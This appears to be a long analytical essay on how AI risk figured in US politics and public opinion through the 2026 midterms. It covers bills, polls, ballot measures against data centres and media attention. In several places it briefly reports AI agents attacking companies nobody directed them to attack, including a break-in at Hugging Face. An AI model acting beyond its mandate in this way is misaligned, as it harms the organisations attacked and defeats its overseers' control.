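In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that outside evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

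On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement in 2023. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, responded by asking how many more such warnings lawmakers needed, and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have already introduced companion bills to do this, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The bills would restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is working, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Joe Biden's 2023 order, and the consequences are far more severe. Both bills are still in committee.

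Other measures are more likely to pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for laws on data centres, the safety of advanced models, cybersecurity, workers and civil rights. It also thinks the outgoing Congress may restrict exports of AI chips. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Congress was therefore moving fastest on electricity costs, and a law on loss of control seemed much further off.

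The main obstacle is Trump's veto. A safety bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, according to *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* by Wiblin, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that wants more action on AI risk. But overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin suggests starting with measures that both parties like, such as better protection of model weights against theft. Congress could also attach AI rules to bills it must pass anyway.

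The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* welcomes the veto as a defence against heavy regulation. Cato, a libertarian think tank, worries that a government with the power to shut down models could use that power against companies whose models produce content the government dislikes, and wants officials to have to justify a shutdown before a judge. This is a serious concern, but a court hearing could be too slow when a model is already attacking other systems. Cato prefers a narrow, objective definition of catastrophic risk and cites one from a draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers. That definition uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage as New York's law.

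The talks with China also continued. In November, Bessent said the two countries would exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he also said they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi. The leaders discussed AI there. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is unclear whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue.

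At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle AI. He called the technology almost completely good, with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. The race with China remained the administration's main concern, but its officials now also discussed AI's dangers.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Many of the people warning about AI in 2026 also sold it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, and Alberto mentions one reading of the essay as a marketing ploy. Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement".

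Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the fullest case that warnings about existential risk serve AI companies. He argues that the companies draw attention to enormous future dangers so that present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small, whereas tobacco companies defended themselves by asking for more evidence of harm. In his view, the warnings also imply that only the companies can control what they have built. He notes that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe it. In September that year, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He doubts that executives planned this together and thinks they more likely saw that the story worked.

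The EU's decision to delay its rules on high-risk uses, but not its duties on general-purpose models, gives this argument some support. But Aleph Alpha's lobbying in 2023 conflicted with the strategy Kayser-Bril describes, because the company wanted the law to cover uses rather than models. Company strategy also can't explain where the warnings came from, since computer scientists were discussing loss of control in 2009, six years before OpenAI was founded. And in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms.

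The objection is stronger against the remedies. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down together, the leaders keep their lead, and Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are now so far ahead that others will struggle to catch them. A speed limit could still be a good idea, but legislators have good reason to ask smaller companies and independent experts how to design one.

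The argument that AI companies' warnings are advertising is much weaker against the evidence of danger. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) judged that the AI Security Institute's tests supported Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack, had nothing to gain from advertising OpenAI's agents. The incidents may have made the models look powerful, but they also made the developers look careless, and shelving a new model costs money. Giving outside evaluators real access would also let people check a company's warnings without trusting its motives.

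### Events where there had been forecasts

The main difference from 2023 is that politicians could now respond to actual incidents. By September 2026, AI agents had attacked companies that nobody had told them to attack, and outside investigators had described the agents' behaviour. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, a sceptic could still dismiss the gravest warnings as speculation.

This return of attention fits the panic-neglect account better than the first surge did, because visible incidents came before most of the activity. The fit is still imperfect, because the meeting with the banks and the tests of Mythos came three months before the attack on Hugging Face, so officials were already reacting to what a model could do. Unlike Ebola, the incidents also killed nobody. They harmed a few organisations, and most of the alarm was still about what a more capable system might do next.

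Downs's account also needs some adjustment. He expected occasional revivals of interest, and a few weeks of headlines about rogue agents would have fit that pattern. But developers held back their own models, and the United States and China set up a communication channel for AI accidents. Both steps went beyond anything companies or governments had done at the first peak. The heads of several leading labs were now asking for limits on how fast they could develop AI, and the American president was refusing.

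## Public concern and voters' priorities from 2021 to the 2026 midterm elections

Developers, officials and senators brought AI risk back into national politics in 2026. American voters had become worried about AI in 2023, but few treated it as a priority. Poll results therefore differ greatly depending on whether pollsters asked how worried people were or what they wanted politicians to deal with.

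### Concern rose in 2023 and stayed high

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington. It asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. By August 2023 it had jumped to 52 per cent. It was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025, and the latest reading is again 52 per cent.

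American opinion therefore shifted during the surge of 2023 and has not shifted back. Dutch opinion had recovered by the summer of 2023, but the Dutch panel rated ChatGPT, whereas Pew asks about AI in general.

Reuters/Ipsos polls on whether AI threatens humanity are similarly steady. In May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans thought it could. In October 2026, even after a summer in which AI agents attacked outside companies, 62 per cent of voters saw a risk to humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The 2023 poll covered all adults and the October 2026 poll only voters, which could hide a change of a few points but probably not a large one.

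Worry did increase on one repeated question. In December 2025, 63 per cent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Pew asks people to choose between concern and excitement, while Fox asks how worried they are, so the increase may come from people who were already concerned becoming more worried. It came before the warnings and incidents of 2026.

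The Fox poll is also evidence against the tech panic account, in which people calm down as they get used to a technology. The share of voters using AI at least monthly rose from 42 to 48 per cent in the second half of 2025. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use it that often, and worry among the under-30s rose by 13 points in two years, nearly twice the average increase. These figures give no sign that using AI reassures people, though they don't prove that it makes them anxious, because the individuals who worry may not be the ones who use it.

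People also do not feel that they understand AI better. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults who thought they knew a good amount or a great deal about it was 47 per cent in April 2025 and 45 per cent in March 2026.

Downs expected alarm to come with confidence in a solution, and Fox has also asked voters about that confidence. In January 2026, 63 per cent had little or no confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) describes as largely consistent since 2023. So most voters were doubtful even at the height of the first surge, when politicians were announcing agreements. Some of this distrust depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of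 the government's ability to regulate AI.

### How many voters called AI a priority

Almost no one names AI when Gallup asks an open question about the country's most important problem. The nearest category is "advancement of computers/technology". In July 2026, about 3 of 1,200 respondents, after weighting, gave an answer of that kind, according to Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026). The figure in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table was 1 per cent in August and September, but it had also been 1 per cent in April, so there is little sign of a trend.

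The question misses a lot, because someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "jobs", and someone angry about electricity bills may answer "inflation". The environment, pollution and climate change together also got only 1 per cent in July.

Navigator Research, a polling project for progressive groups, lets people choose five priorities from a list. In its early December survey of 1,000 registered voters, reported in *2025 Wrapped* (2025), 7 per cent included AI, the same share as for vaccines and for free speech, while 57 per cent chose inflation and 16 per cent chose climate change and the environment. Only 7 per cent thought AI was among the things Republicans in Congress were focused on, and 6 per cent thought the same of Democrats.

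Press reports have since put the share of voters choosing AI at 21 per cent, a threefold rise within a year. The earlier figure is Navigator's own, but the later one is second-hand, and a change in the list of issues could explain part of the rise. An increase is still plausible, because another firm found one at about the same time. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), from early in the year, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. If these findings are right, AI was already becoming a higher priority before Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

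People can hear a lot about an issue without considering it a priority. In a June 2026 survey by the communications firm Narrative Strategies (2026), 48 per cent of voters said they had recently heard a lot about AI, compared with 36 per cent for health care costs. Yet in Navigator's survey the previous December, six times as many people had chosen health care as a priority as had chosen AI. The June survey did not use a random sample, but the contrast is large.

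The November exit poll gave the highest figures. According to CNN, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. The Cato Institute, citing NBC's exit polls, gives similar combined figures for Ohio (55 per cent), Texas (57 per cent) and Mississippi (53 per cent). The state figures probably don't confirm CNN's result independently, because in 2025 one company, SSRS, polled voters for CNN, NBC and four other news organisations, according to CBS News.

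SSRS reaches people by post, phone, text and online panels as well as at polling stations, so its surveys should include those who voted early. The question's weakness is that voters could call any number of issues crucial, and Cato notes that AI came last in several exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption.

Cato also cites two polls in which people had to choose between issues. In October, fewer than 1 per cent of voters told the *New York Times* and Siena that AI and data centres were the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, AI and data centres ranked tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. Cato opposes most AI regulation and has a reason to play the issue down, but it conducted neither poll.

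The table arranges the main results by how much the question forced people to choose.

| What people were asked | Date | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, in their own words (Gallup) | September 2026 | 1%, for all computers and technology |
| Most important issue in their vote for Congress (*New York Times*/Siena) | October 2026 | Under 1%, with data centres |
| Five priorities from a list (Navigator Research) | December 2025 | 7% |
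| The same, according to press reports | 2026 | 21% |
| Whether it was crucial to their vote (exit poll) | November 2026 | 23%, with data centres |
| Whether it was crucial or a major factor (exit poll) | November 2026 | 56%, with data centres |

These answers are consistent if AI was one consideration for many voters and the deciding one for very few, as it was. Because the level depends on the question, only repeated questions can show a rise. The case that AI became a higher priority therefore depends on Navigator and Blue Rose, since the exit poll has no earlier reading for comparison.

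### Steady concern and rising salience

Americans were as worried about AI in 2025 as in 2023. This steady concern fits Downs's account better than the tech panic account, because Downs allows that people can lose interest in a problem they still believe is real. It also gives no sign of the complacency behind panic and neglect.

However, the polls don't show people losing interest. AI was already near the bottom of voters' lists of priorities in December 2025, and then rose. No comparable poll exists from 2023, so a small earlier peak could have been missed.

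If concern about AI stayed flat while voters gave the issue higher priority, the events of 2026 did not raise its priority mainly by convincing people that AI was dangerous. About half of Americans had already been more concerned than excited for three years, but they may have lacked a reason to act on that concern, such as a building planned nearby or a candidate who raised the subject. Voters may therefore have entered Downs's second stage only in 2026, well after politicians and experts. If so, any decline in their attention through boredom is still to come.

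That reading assumes voters' new priority and their old worry are about the same thing. The exit poll and the *Times* poll combined AI with data centres, and someone who votes against a data centre because of its noise may not have thought about losing control of AI.

### Hacking, extinction and jobs

In an October 2026 ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll that covered several dangers of AI separately, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of hacking and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. The summer's attacks may have raised the hacking figure, but there is no earlier reading to compare it with. The extinction figure is high for a danger that most news coverage of AI had barely mentioned in 2023.

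The share of people who fear the worst depends heavily on the wording, so reputable polls can be cited both for and against the claim that the public fears extinction. The same month, Reuters/Ipsos found that almost twice as many voters saw a risk to humankind, but those voters may have thought the risk was small or had harms short of extinction in mind. In March, 52 per cent of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, according to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*.

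More people think AI will hurt employment than worry about their own jobs. In April, 56 per cent of voters said AI hurts job creation and 21 per cent said it helps, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. They were more negative only about its effect on privacy. But in February and March, 28 per cent of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that they were very or somewhat worried about losing their job or hours to AI. Nearly a third of the sample did not work, so about 40 per cent of those who did were worried.

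In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Boston 25 News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. Competitiveness had been the dominant framing in official language in 2025, but it had not persuaded most of the public.

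Other polls also found support for caution. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters told Fox that they preferred careful development over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In May 2026, 80 per cent wanted regulation to put the public interest ahead of innovation, and 77 per cent called federal action extremely or very urgent, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Respondents could choose these answers without giving anything up. In 2024, support for SB 1047 fell when the California Chamber of Commerce's pollster described possible drawbacks.

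The parties' supporters fear somewhat different things. Concern about AI taking control was highest among very conservative voters (63 per cent) and supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (61 per cent). In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Neither party has gained much from these concerns. In April, voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI by 51 per cent to 46, a lead within the margin of error.

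### Opposition to data centres

Data centres are a highly visible part of the AI industry. In a Quinnipiac poll from late September 2026, nearly three-quarters of voters opposed having one in their community, including 85 per cent of Democrats, 76 per cent of independents and 55 per cent of Republicans (WSHU, *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, 2026). Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac analyst, attributed the opposition to worries about the environment, noise and energy use.

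Annenberg's survey that spring had found much less opposition, with 49 per cent against new data centres in their area and 21 per cent in favour. The 25-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much opposition rose over the half-year, because Annenberg allowed people to answer "neither" and 30 per cent did. Some increase is likely, though, as Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* reported one among likely voters in July.

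Wording matters even more when pollsters describe a policy. In Navigator Research's polling, the argument that the country should slow or stop building data centres because they drain local energy and enrich billionaires won approval by 4 points. A proposal to build more of them while protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their share won approval by 44. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 54 per cent of adults said in June that they were worried about the health effects of AI data centres, but the question was worded as if such effects existed.

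Data centres share two of the qualities that Downs thought might keep pollution in the public's mind, since people can see them and can blame a few companies for them. Opposing a data centre also requires little sacrifice, because voters who keep one out of their town can still use chatbots that run elsewhere. This makes local opposition easy to sustain, but it doesn't show that voters would accept the sacrifices that come with slowing AI itself.

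### The ballot measures

On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). These votes had legal effect, which makes them better evidence of what people will do than surveys.

Cato is more cautious, noting that 21 of the successful measures, more than half, were in Ohio. Some measures were bans or moratoriums, while others only required approval for new data centres or changed zoning rules. Cato thinks local communities should make such decisions, even when they reject data centres, but it objects to Senator Bernie Sanders using the measures to argue for a national ban.

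Sanders's inference is weak. Communities usually vote on a data centre because some residents are already angry about one, so the places that voted are not typical of the country. A majority for requiring approval in one county also doesn't show that most voters in every other county would support a ban.

### What the campaign money achieved

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has support from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker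 Tech Influence Watch, which Stan cites.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, in the June Democratic primary for the state's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that race, the networks avoided close contests. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed federal spending records up to late October and found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers he interviewed thought the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, although spending in safe seats can also gain goodwill with people who are certain to win.

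Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network also lost. Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had backed losing Republicans too.

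*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that anger over data centres contributed to the Democratic victories. It may have done so in some places. In the states Cato examined, voters who called AI a crucial or major factor were more likely to vote Democratic. But Democrats were already more opposed to data centres, so many of these voters would probably have supported the party anyway. Republicans lost across the country in an election dominated by the economy, so the losses of Republicans backed by AI money don't show that the money or the issue hurt them.

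The networks' own advertising makes the results even harder to interpret. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reported that their television and digital ads had largely avoided AI. Some candidates did campaign on it. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election, tied it to jobs and affordability, and proposed a ban on superintelligence. But in most races where the networks spent heavily, voters saw ads about other issues.

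## Whether progress in AI capabilities renews attention

Americans were about as worried about AI in 2026 as in 2023, although the systems had improved enormously. Yet attention to the dangers returned in 2026, and progress in AI is an obvious possible cause. The renewal hypothesis is that attention to AI risk does not follow Downs's cycle because AI keeps getting more hazardous, companies sell it to the public and people use it every day. About half of American adults said in 2026 that they had used a chatbot, a share nearly 50 per cent higher than in 2024, according to *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, a *Wall Street Journal* story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

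Fossil fuels have the same three features: the climate keeps warming, companies sell petrol to the public, and people drive every day. Yet attention to climate change has risen and fallen several times. If AI is different, it is probably because the product visibly changes, unlike petrol. A new AI model can often do something the previous one couldn't, so each model could be news.

Progress could renew attention through a release that people can try, such as ChatGPT, through an incident that a more capable system makes possible, such as the attack on Hugging Face, or through a warning from a developer who has seen what its systems can do. Companies choose when to release a model and want customers to be excited about it. Media critics and researchers think company announcements heavily shape AI coverage, according to Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s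 happening*, so a release is more likely to produce news about a product than about a danger. Nobody plans an incident, and it embarrasses the company responsible. A developer can give a warning without public evidence, so its effect depends on whether people trust whoever gives it.

### Peaks in news and searches

News coverage of generative AI grew abruptly in 2023. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025) counted 293,729 mainstream articles on the subject worldwide between January 2022 and July 2025. The monthly total was below 1,000 throughout 2022 and about twelve times as high by June 2023. It peaked in January 2024 and had nearly halved by March 2025. The researchers also used software to group similar articles, which shows what journalists covered in the busiest months.

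The table lists the main peaks in this count, along with rises in searches and in stories about extinction. The last column shows how progress in AI could have led to each peak or rise.

| When | What rose | What was happening | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Generative AI news | ChatGPT, then two months old | Release |
| March 2023 | Generative AI news | GPT-4 | Release |
| May–June 2023 | Stories about extinction | Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement | Warning |
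| November 2023 | Generative AI news | Altman's dismissal and return | None |
| January 2024 | Generative AI news, to its highest level | Forecasts for the year, Samsung phones and Microsoft's market value | None |
| May 2024 | Generative AI news | GPT-4o, Google's AI search and the EU AI Act | Release, in part |
| January–February 2025 | Generative AI news | DeepSeek's R1 | Release |
| June–July 2025 | Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" | No clear trigger | Unknown |
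| August 2025 | Searches for "AI regulation" | Reports of suicides linked to chatbots | Incident |
| September 2026 | Searches and Wikipedia views about extinction | An Anthropic researcher's warning, two months after the attack on Hugging Face | Warning |

The releases raised coverage of AI in general, but stories about extinction increased at a different time. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* says that doomsday scenarios filled the media in June 2023, when *Time* put "The end of humanity" on its cover. That was seven months after ChatGPT's release. If trying the chatbot had been enough to frighten people, the alarm should have come around January, when coverage of ChatGPT first peaked. Instead, it came after the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement.

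Those warnings hardly appear in the count of generative AI news. The main topics that Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues list for 2023 do not include the extinction statement or the Bletchley summit, and the pause letter comes up only in an item about Elon Musk's plans for a chatbot. But the list is selective, and the researchers searched for terms such as "generative AI" and "large language model" in the headline and roughly the next 300 characters, so they would have missed many articles about extinction that simply said "AI". These terms may also exaggerate the fall in 2025, if journalists had stopped writing "generative" by then. The search also picked up some irrelevant articles. The Greek terms included the ordinary phrase for artificial intelligence, which probably explains why Greece's search for undeclared swimming pools was a leading topic in May 2023.

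Most of the coverage was favourable. Software rated fewer than 30 per cent of the mainstream articles negative. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review of 30 other studies, most of which found a strong increase in AI news with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". A peak in AI news is therefore weak evidence of a peak in attention to risk.

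Public interest in AI products was strong in 2025, a year when officials discussed AI mostly in terms of competitiveness. American searches for ChatGPT and Gemini both peaked in mid-September, and Gemini topped Google's worldwide Year in Search list for that year, according to Macao News.

Searches that mention risk measure attention to AI risk more directly, but they are harder to interpret. On 5 June 2025, Google Trends showed a jump in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety". The figures stayed high until 1 August, then dropped straight back to their earlier trend. The European Commission's consultation on its AI rules can't have caused the jump, because it opened a day later, on 6 June. Automated queries may have caused it, since chatbots now run searches on their users' behalf. Assertive Media, a marketing agency, suspects that such queries are inflating Google's figures, although Google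 tries to filter them out.

In September 2026, searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by more than 5,000 per cent from the month before, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*. The article links the rise to the warning from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, but gives no starting level. Searches for "AI extinction" were very low in 2023, so even a fiftyfold rise could mean few searches. Searches for water purification tablets and instructions for making stone tools also rose sharply, though these may have had little to do with AI.

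Wikipedia page views are better evidence. Hindustan Times reports that views of the article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold in the week of Coxon's warning and set a record, so more people were reading it than at the peak of the first surge in 2023. This is hard to reconcile with the tech panic account, in which each new panic is weaker than the last.

### Advances that few people noticed

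Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by 3.0 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, or less than 3 points a year, and by about 14 to 15 points a year after that. The pause letter, Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit came during the slow period, and the Paris and New Delhi summits came during the fast one.

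Attention to risk surged while the index was rising slowly, and official interest cooled while it was rising about five times as fast. This rules out the simplest form of the renewal hypothesis, in which attention rises and falls with the speed of progress. It doesn't show that fast progress reduces attention, because there is only one slow period and one fast one, and the United States changed president during the fast one.

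Starting the comparison at GPT-4 also somewhat biases it against the hypothesis, because GPT-4 was a large advance on the model behind the original ChatGPT and people may still have been reacting to that jump months later. Attention could likewise have lagged behind the progress of 2024 and 2025 until the summer of 2026. But if the lag can be a few months in one case and more than a year in another, the hypothesis can be made to fit almost any record.

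Individual models provide a sharper test of whether gains in capability renew attention. GPT-4o scored only slightly higher than GPT-4, but its launch was a leading topic in a peak month. OpenAI had made it available to free users and shown people holding spoken conversations with it. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024 and in full that December, was much better at mathematics and programming because it worked through problems at length before answering. Neither month was a peak. DeepSeek's R1 dominated the news in January 2025.

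DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 were about equally capable, so capability can't explain why R1 attracted so much more attention. Unlike o1, R1 was cheap, free to download and Chinese. Its release led several governments to ban DeepSeek's products over security and data privacy, so it renewed attention to some risks, although loss of control was not prominent among them.

A benchmark index is a poor guide to what the public notices. Most people never ask a chatbot to solve advanced mathematics problems, so they may see little difference when it gets better at them. They notice a realistic voice or a lower price, which may not raise a model's score. The index also measures how well models perform the tasks they are given, not what they do unasked, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

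Gradual improvement can also have sudden effects. In the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, for example, a model must complete every step to take over the network. A more plausible version of the hypothesis is therefore that attention returns when AI can do something new that matters to people outside the field. The reaction of officials and banks to Claude Mythos Preview fits this version. The public seems to have reacted much less that spring, perhaps because few people could try the model.

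If more capable systems kept causing more alarming incidents, incidents should make up a growing share of AI news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a database of media reports that had nearly 19,000 entries by November 2026. According to its website, incidents are getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That statement is undated and may predate the attacks of summer 2026.

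Many entries for early November 2026 involved people misusing familiar tools. In one, criminals made a fake video of a Brazilian businessman to advertise an investment fraud. Others depended on newer abilities. Hackers used an AI agent called Artex to find exposed passwords in public code, and in some cases agents then took sensitive data from Microsoft's cloud service within five minutes. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go. Attention to one danger can therefore rise while attention to another falls, even though both involve the same technology.

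### How two releases changed one forum

ChatGPT and GPT-4 also affected what people who already worried about AI discussed. Researchers analysed 884 posts on AI risk from LessWrong, an online forum where people had debated the subject for over a decade. The posts came from the years immediately before and after ChatGPT's release. Some were about abstract risks, such as a future superintelligence with the wrong goals, and others were about tangible ones, such as criminals using a current chatbot to write malware. The researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each category and used software to classify each post by which set it resembled more. The classifications matched the consensus of human readers for 85 per cent of a sample of 40 posts.

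The share of posts that leaned towards tangible risk rose from 28.5 per cent before ChatGPT to 39.5 per cent after it. Without the most ambiguous posts, the average shifted by about 0.4 standard deviations. The shift after GPT-4 was about 0.3 standard deviations, and it was no longer statistically significant among only the clearest posts.

If capability alone were driving the discussion, GPT-4 should have had a larger effect than ChatGPT, because it was the more capable model. But the two effects are hard to compare. ChatGPT had already been changing what people wrote about for more than three months before GPT-4 was released, and some of the shift after GPT-4 may have been a response to the pause letter, which appeared soon afterward.

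LessWrong's users are a narrow group. In a 2023 survey of 558 users, the median age was 29, about 89 per cent were recorded as male at birth, and more than half worked in computing. They already knew about the risk of losing control of AI before ChatGPT. The researchers also measured the mix of topics, not how much attention people paid to AI risk overall. Their results suggest that a release can turn specialists' attention towards present dangers, but give no reason to expect the same of voters or parents.

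### Other explanations for the rise in 2026

The priority voters gave AI and the fear of extinction both rose in 2026, but they may have had different causes. Voters were already giving AI a higher priority by early in the year, before Mythos and the summer's incidents, whereas fear of extinction surged in September. Hindustan Times describes that surge as the tipping point of a months-long backlash over data centres, job losses, AI-enabled surveillance cameras and the attack on Hugging Face.

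Worries about jobs and electricity bills are a good explanation for the early rise. A worker who fears being replaced, or a household that blames a data centre for its bills, has a reason to want politicians to act. These worries don't explain why people suddenly looked up human extinction, though they may have made people more willing to believe that AI companies were reckless.

Progress in AI may have contributed to these grievances, since companies replace workers and build data centres partly because models have become more useful. But if every consequence of better AI counts as renewal, no evidence could contradict the hypothesis. A resident who objects to a noisy data centre is reacting to the industry's growth, and would probably object even if its models had stopped improving.

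The election probably amplified the concern but did not create it. Coxon's warning came about two months before the vote, when members of Congress had a strong reason to respond to worried constituents. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said two parents asked him about AI at his daughter's hockey game that week. But the two AI super PAC networks had largely avoided the subject in their advertising, and politicians were still working on AI risk after the election.

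Elite cues are another possible explanation, since people often form opinions on unfamiliar subjects by following experts, politicians or celebrities they trust. The television host Jimmy Kimmel, the actor Matt Damon and the singer Sheryl Crow all spoke about AI that week, but they were joining an argument that Coxon had started, so they could have spread the alarm but not started it. Cues from politicians also seem to have had little effect on concern in 2025, when the White House talked mainly about winning the AI race and Americans stayed about as worried as before.

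Coxon's own warning was a cue from an expert, and it seems to have mattered most. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, had been giving much the same warning for years and said it "never broke containment until now". Daniel Roher had expected his documentary about AI risk, released in March, to have more impact. A warning alone is clearly not enough. Coxon, by contrast, had just left a leading developer, and people had recently heard that AI agents had attacked a real company. An executive at the cybersecurity company Quest Software said the posts from Anthropic employees and the attack had together changed what his customers were asking about.

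People also came across the warning on social media without looking for it. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who saw insiders' posts about extinction while walking home from her children's school. It may have helped that, for parents, the warning was about their own children. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages a year earlier, those about children did much better than those about existential risk.

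Campaigners and AI companies wanted people to hear warnings about AI risk, but they had been issuing them since at least 2023, so their efforts don't explain why the public responded so strongly that week. Some people thought the alarm was manufactured. Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry suggested that nonprofits worried about AI had worked with Coxon to amplify his message. Coxon said he had consulted others who had left AI companies, but the decision to leave was his own. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* blames the industry for imposing the story of extinction on everyone else.

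Much of the evidence about the September surge is anecdotal, and the *Wall Street Journal* had a reason to report a large response to Coxon's warning because it had published the warning itself. The alarm was also uneven. An executive coach spoke to about a dozen chief executives at a Bay Area event that Thursday, and none of them took seriously the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

### Whether people get used to the danger

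Habituation would work against renewed attention, because people react less to something they have seen or heard many times. In *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, an editorial about Coxon's warning, The Indian Express argued that "doomsday is passé". It said people already live with nuclear weapons and climate change and, like smokers, carry on despite knowing the danger.

Past warnings of catastrophe give people some reason to be unimpressed by new ones. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that after the heavy use of chemical weapons in the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Armies hardly used chemical weapons in the Second World War. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war. Palladium's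 *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds the examples of pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

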